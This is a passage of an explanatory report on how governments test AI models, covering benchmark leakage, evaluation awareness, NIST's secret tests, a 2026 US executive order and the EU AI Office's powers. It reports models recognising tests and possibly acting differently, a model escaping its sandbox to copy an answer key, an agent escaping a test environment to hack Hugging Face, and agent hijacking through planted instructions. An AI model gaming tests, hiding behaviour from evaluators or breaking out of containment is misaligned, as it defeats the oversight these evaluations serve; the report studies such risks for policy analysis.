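$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same trick gets about 62% on a yes-or-no test with 641 questions, the size of the quantum-dot set, and only 53% on one with 10,000, the size of the genome set. Small tests wear out much faster.

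Real developers use the milder method of training several versions of a model, keeping the one that scores best and continuing from there, which also fits the model to chance results on one test. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites work by Singh and colleagues on chatbot arenas, which rank models against each other. They found that OpenAI, Meta and Google could get more data from the arenas than others could, and tested multiple variants in ways that gamed the rankings.

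NIST's one good defence against this is that it posts the results of every submitted system along with the organisation's name, so a hundred attempts by one company would be visible. But its road map sets no limit on how often a developer may resubmit. The data providers also know the answers, which makes them another possible source of leaks. If an AI company supplied a dataset, NIST would have to avoid testing that company's models on it.

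### How much leaks in practice

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* has some of the most direct evidence. The researchers tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, on 20 public benchmarks. They showed each model a few solved examples and one new question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if its full text, any options and the reference answer all matched.

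Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typing error in one of them. It also recited 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and under 1% of GSM8K. On a few of the tests, such as MATH-500, no model recited anything. Developers can apparently keep much of this material out of their training data, or at least stop their models from reciting it.

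The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first of the four to last. This correction is too harsh. In the example above, a model whose true ability is 50% would score only 35% (70 out of 200). ERNIE's figures show the same thing. It earned 17.2 points from the roughly 20% of GSM8K questions that had not leaked, so it got about 86% of them right, against 91% on the whole test. Either ERNIE can do school maths or it had memorised more questions than it recited. The recitation proves that the questions were in the training data, but not how much of the score they explain.

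The evidence on agents is less direct. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports Schaeffer and Räuker's audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark whose grading scripts are hidden from the agent. Kimi K3.1 stated rules from those scripts as if they were in its instructions in 23% of its attempts, while the earlier Kimi K3 never did. In a replication, Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks and Kimi K3 on one.

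One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and specifies no vocal ranges. When Schaeffer and Räuker had Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, the list included all four ranges that the script checks. A music student might have guessed those ranges, and an automatic judge did the counting, so some of the counted cases may be false. When they edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule, which is harder to explain away.

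Small changes to familiar tasks also lower scores. On 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 84% of the originals and 68% of the altered versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 76% to 63%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder.

OpenAI gave up on a whole benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, for such reasons. It consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns to see what they remembered. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to do so.

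A model with internet access can look up published test answers instead of memorizing them. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that a model got online during a cybersecurity test and copied the published answer key, which it could not have done if the key had been unpublished.

### Hidden tests still look like tests

Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from training on them, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested, and might then behave better than usual or deliberately do badly. This hardly matters when the test uses pictures of quantum dots, but it matters a great deal when an institute wants to know whether a model would deceive its users or sabotage their work.

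*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The team, which includes two researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each was a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three closed families the newest model scored highest.

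Asking a model directly gives it a hint it would not get in ordinary work, so Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. Much of the test set consists of short questions and answers, while coding sessions make up a larger share of the real transcripts. This difference may also have made the two sets easier to tell apart.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this with evidence from the internal signals of six models. Simple classifiers trained on those signals separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

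It is much less clear that recognition changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises the conflicting findings. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and could remove the difference by adjusting the model's internal activations. This shows that recognition can change behaviour in a model trained to respond that way. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark that they are in a test. Evaluators still take the possibility seriously, and one declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

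An institute that kept its questions secret and did no research could not know whether its tests had this problem. Li and colleagues released their software openly, and it works with any test written for Inspect, so an institute could use it to measure how recognisable a secret test is without showing the test to anyone.

### Mistakes that outsiders cannot find

SWE-bench Verified also had faults unrelated to leaks. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems, chosen because its o3 model often failed them, and had at least six engineers examine each. They found serious flaws in 82 problems, which is 59% of those audited and 16% of the benchmark. Some tests rejected correct repairs, for instance by requiring a function name the task never mentioned, and others checked for features the task did not specify. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The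 best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

Three experts had reviewed every one of those problems in 2024 and missed the flaws. OpenAI helped create the benchmark, so it would have had access even if the problems had been secret. But because they were public, anyone else could have done the same audit, and anyone can now check OpenAI's.

Nobody outside NIST can do that for AITE. NIST (2026) had four experts independently inspect all the labelled diagrams for the quantum-dot test. For the genome test, NIST (2026) relied on a method that earlier work had validated and on spot checks by an expert. Spot checks seem thin for 10,000 items, given what three reviewers per problem missed in SWE-bench.

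The first results are somewhat concerning. The example model's average error on the genome task was 0.56 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.57), worse than the 0.50 expected from flipping a coin. The model may be misreading the images, the prompt may be confusing, or some answers in the answer key may be reversed. A geneticist could probably find out in an afternoon by checking 50 of the questions. On the quantum dot task, the model also did worse than a program that always assigns a probability of one third to each of the three possibilities.

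Publishing the method at least allows outsiders to check the arithmetic. In the public-safety test plan, NIST (2026) makes a false alarm 20 times as costly as a missed emergency and assumes that emergencies occur 1% of the time. The score is then

$$P_{\text{miss}}+1980\,P_{\text{false alarm}}$$

because $20\times0.99/0.01=1980$. With 3,000 items, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66. The example model scored 0.07, so either it raised no false alarms at all or NIST used different weights from the ones it published. NIST may have wanted to spare dispatchers from constant interruptions, but in an emergency service one would expect a miss to be the worse mistake, and it is possible that somebody swapped the two numbers. A stray phrase in the plan about matching a "target individual" suggests that NIST adapted the formula from another kind of test.

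Secrecy also hurts developers, because a company with a poor score can't rerun the test to see whether its model or NIST's prompt was at fault. Britain's institute, by contrast, has been working with a research coalition to make benchmark results reproducible, as *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes. AITE is still fairly open compared with classified benchmarks. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the American government has declined to release key documents even about the framework for its voluntary tests.

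### Ways to get some of both

Testers can replace their questions before they stop being useful. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a widely used index with nine current tests and lists 14 others as legacy evaluations. NIST also plans to make its tasks harder as models improve. But scores from different years are then no longer comparable unless testers run several models on both the old test and the new one. If they do, the statistical method in NIST's AI 800-3 can put both on one scale. Writing new questions also takes specialists' time in every round, so an agency that hides its questions has to keep paying people who can write good ones.

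A tester can also publish a sample of the questions and keep a private set of the same difficulty. A higher score on the public set suggests a leak. The model in the earlier example would score 65% on 200 public questions and 50% on 200 private ones, a 15-point gap that is well outside the margin of error of about 10 points. If only 10% of the public questions had leaked, the gap would be 5 points and the tester could not tell it from noise. Publishing a sample also helps anyone who wants to train on similar material. OpenAI has switched to the public part of a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks.

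An agency can also release its test questions after retiring them. Outsiders could then look for errors and the agency could correct the old scores, though by then a minister or a buyer may have acted on them. If the agency published a cryptographic fingerprint of the test at the start, outsiders could later confirm that nobody had altered it. For anything posted online, OpenAI recommends passwords and "canary strings", unique pieces of text that let developers who check for them filter a file out of their training data.

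Confidential review would help AITE the most and the soonest. NIST could show a few university geneticists a random sample of the genome items under a non-disclosure agreement, and publish the error rate without the items. A sample of 200 would almost certainly include examples of any fault that affected 5% of the set. Developers would still not learn from the review why their own models had failed.

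Software may eventually make such reviews possible without showing anyone the data. In April 2026 the US centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined, which works on privacy-preserving evaluation, according to AgentScout's *NIST CAISI Partners with OpenMined for Secure AI Evaluation Methods* (2026). The two want to let outsiders audit a model without seeing the company's algorithms or training data. If that works, the same methods might let outsiders audit a government's hidden test.

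## The American order of June 2026: classified tests and a halt to publication

NIST keeps AITE's questions secret but publishes how it scores the answers. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for tests of hacking ability with classified questions and a classified pass mark. A week later the press reported that officials had told the US centre to stop publishing its own reports on models. The order comes close to the narrow role described at the start, in which a state body runs tests and reports to ministers. The six months since give some idea of how that role works in practice.

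### What the centre had published

By June the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, most of them unpublished. Those it had published since Lutnick renamed it were of Chinese models. In autumn 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The centre also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow the planted instructions.

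A later report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Among other things, NIST measured how far the model's answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and found about 26% agreement in Chinese and 7% in English.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, gives the best view of the centre's methods. Staff ran the model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They committed to the set of tests in advance, so they could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. They used cloud servers they controlled, and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. For tests of agents, they used an agent that comes with Inspect, so the American centre does use the British software.

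To combine the results, the centre used a simple relative of the statistical method in NIST's AI 800-3. On the centre's scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by

$$10^{d/400}$$

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek's, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance. The centre concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier, though it looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report.

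Two of the nine benchmarks were held-out tests. One of them is the centre's own PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (secret) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek's score drops 30 points from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench, but this cannot show that the company trained its model on the public test. PortBench is not a private version of SWE-bench Verified with the same difficulty, and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, drops by 32 points. PortBench may simply be better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

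### Were the reports measurement or policy?

A fair objection to these reports is that they served American trade policy as well as measurement. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* quotes Lutnick using the first report to announce that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". NIST's mission page lists helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards among the centre's duties. A laboratory with no stake in the outcome would probably not have started with Chinese models or published so little about American ones.

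Some of the comparisons also favour the American side, though the centre discloses why. For its full report on a later Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested the safeguards of American models as the public gets them, including any filters the company adds. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any protection the Chinese companies' services might add. This comparison suits a business that wants to download and host a model, but it is less informative for one that would use the Chinese company's own service, where the centre warned that results might differ.

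Other findings are hard to explain as propaganda. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This reversed the main finding on cost from 2025. The centre also found GLM-5.2 probably harder to hijack than other models that anyone can download. I see little sign that politics changed the numbers, but it had much more effect on which ones the public saw.

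### Who tests and who decides

The order covers a good deal of ordinary cyber defence, such as protecting federal networks and helping rural hospitals get security tools. Section 3, on testing AI models, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

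| Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Build the classified tests and the framework | The Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), for the Department of War; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), for Homeland Security |
| Advise on both | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and NIST, among others |
| Decide which models are covered | The director of the NSA, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and others in the Department of War |
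| Submit models | Developers that choose to |

NIST is missing from the third row. The US centre, which had tested more models than any other civilian government body, would advise on how to build the tests but have no formal say in what the results meant.

A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't define. Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", organisations that get a model early, partly so they can use it to secure critical infrastructure. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls this access an "early look" at powerful models.

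According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump rejected a stronger draft of the order on 21 May, hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days instead of 30.

Going by the British institute's timings, the government could fit both quick tests and expert probing into a month only if nothing went wrong and the testers already knew what they were looking for.

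The 60-day deadline for building the process is a bigger problem. A useful threshold depends on risk modelling and on tests that predict real attacks, and the British institute was still researching both after years of testing. Nobody can do that research in 60 days, so the agencies must have relied largely on existing tests and methods. The order is an example of a government wanting only results but still depending on earlier evaluation science.

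The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other gaps in July. Big developers might refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order came with no new money. Federal systems would also hold sensitive details of the best models, making those systems an attractive target for spies. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, while biological and chemical weapons remain part of the US centre's duties.

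### The instruction to stop publishing

In the second week of June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

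The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Some administration officials objected that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. They had a point, because only a month earlier the centre had signed new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI for testing models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with such testing.

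The centre still published some assessments during the halt. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, judged the Chinese company's model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then about seven months old. Six days later the centre and Britain's institute released a joint report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached 28.5 steps on average, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven attempts out of ten.

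These two reports from the centre give different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a public test of writing programs that exploit known flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The first gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and the second gives 24%. The most likely reason is a difference in settings or scoring, which matters little here but would matter a lot if 23% were the threshold for a covered model. Outsiders can notice such a difference only when both numbers are public.

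The model reports seem to have stopped after Kimi K3. As of early December, NIST's list of AI news had no report on a newer model, although Moonshot had since released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had ended, and in November ABC News carried an Associated Press story saying that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

That was too sweeping, because the centre was still publishing guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the centre issued in October, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents do things nobody told them to do and get past the company's controls. The practices begin with technical controls and staff training, and the last two are to notify the government and to share information publicly.

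On 24 November the centre also asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring the extra help that people get from an AI system. The public has until 22 February to reply. The draft covers a subject that the international network's guide had left out. It is evaluation science, and the White House does not seem to have stopped it.

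The centre therefore kept publishing guidance on how to test models but stopped publishing the results of its own tests. This has some logic, since methods help everybody and results may be sensitive. But outsiders can't easily judge a method they never see applied, and evaluators reading the uplift draft would learn more from it alongside a real study.

### From August to December

On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finalized the voluntary tests, but did not immediately describe the measures or say how the government would report results (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting the next day. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had disclosed that an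 agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

More than a month later, the White House still had not published the framework, CBS News (2026) reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in early November, Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information.

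Meanwhile, the centre got its second new name in under 18 months. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. Unlike Lutnick's renaming of the centre in 2025, this one came with no new duties.

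Changes in the centre's leadership mattered more. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Also around April, according to a senior Commerce Department official, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, to manage the centre jointly. If that is right, Cairncross already shared control of the centre when he helped to stop it from publishing in June.

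In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to The Information, whose White House source said the reason was problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. By November the centre's staff had instructions to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

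### Would published results help attackers?

The main argument for secrecy is that a test report can guide an attacker. One way to judge the strength of this argument is to ask what an attacker could have learned from the report on GLM-5.2, which the centre published after the halt.

She would have learned that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable hacking model she could download, and that it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks. She would also have learned that Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, against 21% for GLM-5.2. But the centre had tested Mythos with some of its safeguards switched off, and she could not get that version. The information about the Chinese model was far more useful to her, yet officials continued to allow that kind of report for several weeks, which was a strange choice if they wanted to keep results from attackers.

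Even the information about GLM-5.2 would have saved her little, because she could download the model and try it herself. Companies defending their networks are less likely to spend a week testing every new model, so they may gain more from a public warning than she does.

The argument is much stronger for unreleased models. Suppose a tester finds that a new model can break into a common type of hospital software. If the report comes out before the software's maker has fixed the flaw, attackers learn where to look. Security researchers usually tell the maker first and publish later, and the order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs. The risk therefore justifies delaying publication and omitting technical details, but not permanent silence about whether a model is dangerous.

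The risk of helping hackers does not justify withholding the framework, which is supposed to explain how companies submit models and what happens next. A hacker gains nothing from knowing whom a company has to contact. Officials may have other reasons, such as protecting companies' confidential information or their own freedom to change the rules, but the administration has not given those reasons in public.

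The case for involving intelligence agencies is stronger. The NSA knows which techniques foreign hackers use and which systems they are trying to enter, so it can write tests that no university could. Classifying the tests also keeps the questions out of developers' training data.

However, this is a reason for the NSA to run a classified test, not for the centre to stop publishing unclassified ones. The NSA will also often want to use the models whose danger it is judging. The Congressional Research Service describes the review period as time for agencies to examine models for offensive and defensive uses. In a separate memorandum on 5 June, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Wanting to use a powerful model need not make the NSA's tests inaccurate, but it could make officials slower to recommend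 that a company hold the model back, or keener to have it to themselves for a while.

### Senator Budd's letter

On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish again. His letter, which his office released in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), supports the order's aims and praises the NSA's expertise. Budd wanted the NSA and the centre to work together. He argued for publication because leading AI companies regularly work with outside researchers, and open findings help those researchers build on each other's work. He also valued the reports on DeepSeek for helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

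This is the public-goods argument, made by a politician who wants America to win, and it fits the evidence fairly well. DeepSeek V4 looked two months behind on its maker's figures but eight months behind on the centre's. Buyers, investors and rival laboratories could all use that correction for free.

The letter is weaker on whether the centre is needed for this. Anyone with enough computing power can test a downloadable model, and many groups do. Budd does not name a researcher or business that changed its plans because of a report. Other groups would find it hardest to replace the comparison with American models whose safeguards have been switched off, since that requires the cooperation of their developers. Those figures appeared only as a point of comparison in reports about Chinese models, so the public stopped getting them when the reports stopped.

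Budd also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The wording is unclear, but the more natural reading is that the director decides which models are covered. If so, the order itself does not require the halt to publication. It directs the agencies to share assessments "as appropriate", and someone in the administration decided how to interpret that phrase.

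### One agency that sets the standard and checks it

Mingyan (Iris) Liu makes a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Under the order, the NSA director both helps set the standard for a covered model and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. Liu thinks the results are less credible because nobody outside the process has both the knowledge and the position to catch a mistake.

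Mistakes are easy to make because a model's score can depend on the prompt. The centre tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt recommended by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the NSA sets its threshold at 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and that a model solves 64% with the developer's preferred prompt but 58% with a generic one. If the generic prompt is used, the model is not covered, and the government never asks for 30 days of access.

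Chance alone could have the same effect. If the test has 285 tasks, as the centre's capture-the-flag benchmark does, the 95% margin of error around a score of 60% is nearly 6 points either way. The agency might handle this well, for instance by covering any model that scores close to the threshold, but nobody outside the agency can tell whether it does.

Liu proposes that the Department of Defense use federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the federal programme for approving cloud services. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.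 A power company might want early access to a model so that it can fix its own systems before attackers get the same model, but it currently can't find out what it would need to qualify.

An outside assessor would probably have caught the error with the prompt. But the research centres, though independent of the AI companies, are not independent of the Department of Defense, which sponsors them and includes the NSA. An assessor under contract to the department may hesitate to tell it that its threshold is wrong. A second assessment also has to fit into the same 30 days, and Liu accepts that it would add cost and delay, though she considers both manageable.

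There is also precedent for having one body write the rules and apply them. Stein and colleagues found public bodies involved in every step in nuclear cybersecurity, aviation and medical software. The Associated Press gives the example of the American road safety agency, which sets standards, crashes cars into walls and analyses the results. But it publishes the crash data, so carmakers, insurers and journalists can check its work. Combining the two jobs is much riskier when the tests, the threshold and the results are all secret. If the NSA published even its error rates and the number of models it had examined, the case for a separate assessor would be weaker.

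### What the centre gains from the White House

Supporters of the move towards the White House think it could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. This argument is serious because a test result has no effect if nobody with power reads it, and the centre had been a small unit inside a measurement agency, several steps from the president.

The evidence that the centre's connections have helped it is mixed at best. The centre still had only $10 million a year in November, and Congress would have to approve a large increase. Two months after Lutnick reportedly invited the White House officials in, Trump signed an order that gave the main decision to the NSA. But Reuters reported in October that the centre had a role in the framework for tests before release. The order guaranteed NIST only a right to be consulted, so the centre's connections may have helped it get this larger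 role.

Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. The reports on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 came out after White House officials had reportedly begun sharing control, and both include results favourable to Chinese companies. But officials did tell the centre to stop publishing.

The move also makes evaluation science harder to do. The centre is tiny and has lost staff, and its three senior officials presumably supervise much of its work. In the White House they would spend more of their time on the immediate needs of the president's advisers. The uplift draft shows that work on methods can continue for a while under these conditions, but it is unclear who would start the next such project, with no permanent director to argue for it.

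### Has voluntary testing become licensing?

The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence for new AI models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the government had restricted both models to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to one, Claude Fable 5. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

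Section 3 of the order does not authorise a licence, but it does not forbid agencies to use powers they already have, and another clause expressly preserves those powers. A company that declines the voluntary tests breaks no rule, but it risks having the government take its unexamined model off the market, as the government has shown it can do. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' willingness to comply.

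A cautious company would probably choose a government review before release over the risk of a later withdrawal, even though the review could take longer. The government can ask for up to 30 days before release, while Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19. But a company can do its own safety testing during the review, whereas a withdrawal disrupts customers who have already built products on the model. Anthropic also could not have known in June that the withdrawal would last only 19 days.

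One forced withdrawal and one limited release are thin evidence of a licensing system. The Commerce Department acted under export law and could have done the same without the order. Nobody has shown that Anthropic would have avoided the withdrawal by submitting its models for the new tests, which did not yet exist. A real licensing system would also give companies protections they now lack, such as published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a way to appeal. If companies treat the tests as compulsory, they face most of the burden of a licence with few of these protections.

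The restrictions can also push users towards models that the government cannot withdraw once people have downloaded them. One such model, GLM-5.2, came out in mid-June, while Anthropic's models were unavailable, at as little as a quarter of the price of the leading American models. The centre's tests showed that it would help write exploits without refusing.

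## Europe's enforcing office and Japan's coordinating institute

The European AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Companies can't decline an investigation, but they get a written procedure, and a court can cancel their fines. Companies that take part in the voluntary American tests get no published criteria and no way to appeal. Unlike the European office, Japan's AI Safety Institute has no power over companies, and it does little research of its own.

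### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. The main enforcement powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, as reproduced by the European Commission.

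| Power | When the Commission may use it |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | To check whether a company complies with the Act |
| Test a model | When the documents are insufficient for that check, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Request safeguards | When a test has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
| Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
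| Fine the company | When it has broken the rules, given misleading information, refused access or ignored a requested measure, deliberately or through negligence |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

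Under the Act, the office turns to documents before testing when it checks whether a company complies. The European Commission also calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with companies the first tool of choice, and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. Much of the job is therefore reading what companies write and asking them about it, which is closer to auditing than to running tests.

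When the office does test a model, it can get better access than a voluntary tester can count on. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the office ask for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), access to the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. This access can match or exceed what the company's own employees have. METR had similar access at Anthropic, but could not insist when the company dropped one of the planned checks. The European Commission can fine a company that refuses access.

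The same regulation helps prevent teaching to the test. If an outsider runs secret questions on a company's servers, the company's logs may record them. The Commission can order the company to switch off that logging, so the questions can stay secret even when the office has to use the company's servers.

### Who does the technical work

In July 2026 a Commission official said the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in the safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Other counts differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the enforcing unit at 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40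 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget.

Stein and colleagues consulted experts who estimated that fully examining one highly critical model would take 45 to 425 staff-months. The safety team's 38 people supply 456 staff-months a year, enough to examine about ten models at the low estimate or one at the high estimate if they did nothing else. They also have to read companies' risk assessments and follow up incidents, so the office will need outside help for most deep tests.

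Some of that help comes from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics. Its members include Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo. The European Commission lists advising on evaluation methods and warning the office about systemic risks among the panel's tasks. A warning needs a simple majority and can prompt the office to test a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. In October the panel held a special meeting on models escaping control. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and his work includes model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

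The office also contracts out some of the work, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance. Most of the contracts covered a single kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, and included risk modelling and building evaluation tools. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, has also studied AI evaluation, including in a 2025 review of about 100 studies that criticised AI benchmarks.

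The European Union therefore pays for some evaluation science, though apparently much less than Britain. The €9 million covered several contracts in total, while the British institute has £66 million a year. The comparison is rough, because the British figure also covers tests and research on safeguards, and the AI Office's staffing figures don't show how much time its staff spend on methods.

Hiring outsiders to run the tests may be difficult because the evaluators who know the newest models best often learned about them by working with the developers. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contract with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution against lenient auditors, and the regulation does not automatically exclude experts who have had such contracts. But if the Commission applies the rule strictly,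 it may have to choose between experience and independence, or train more of its own testers.

### The summer's escapes and the research exemption

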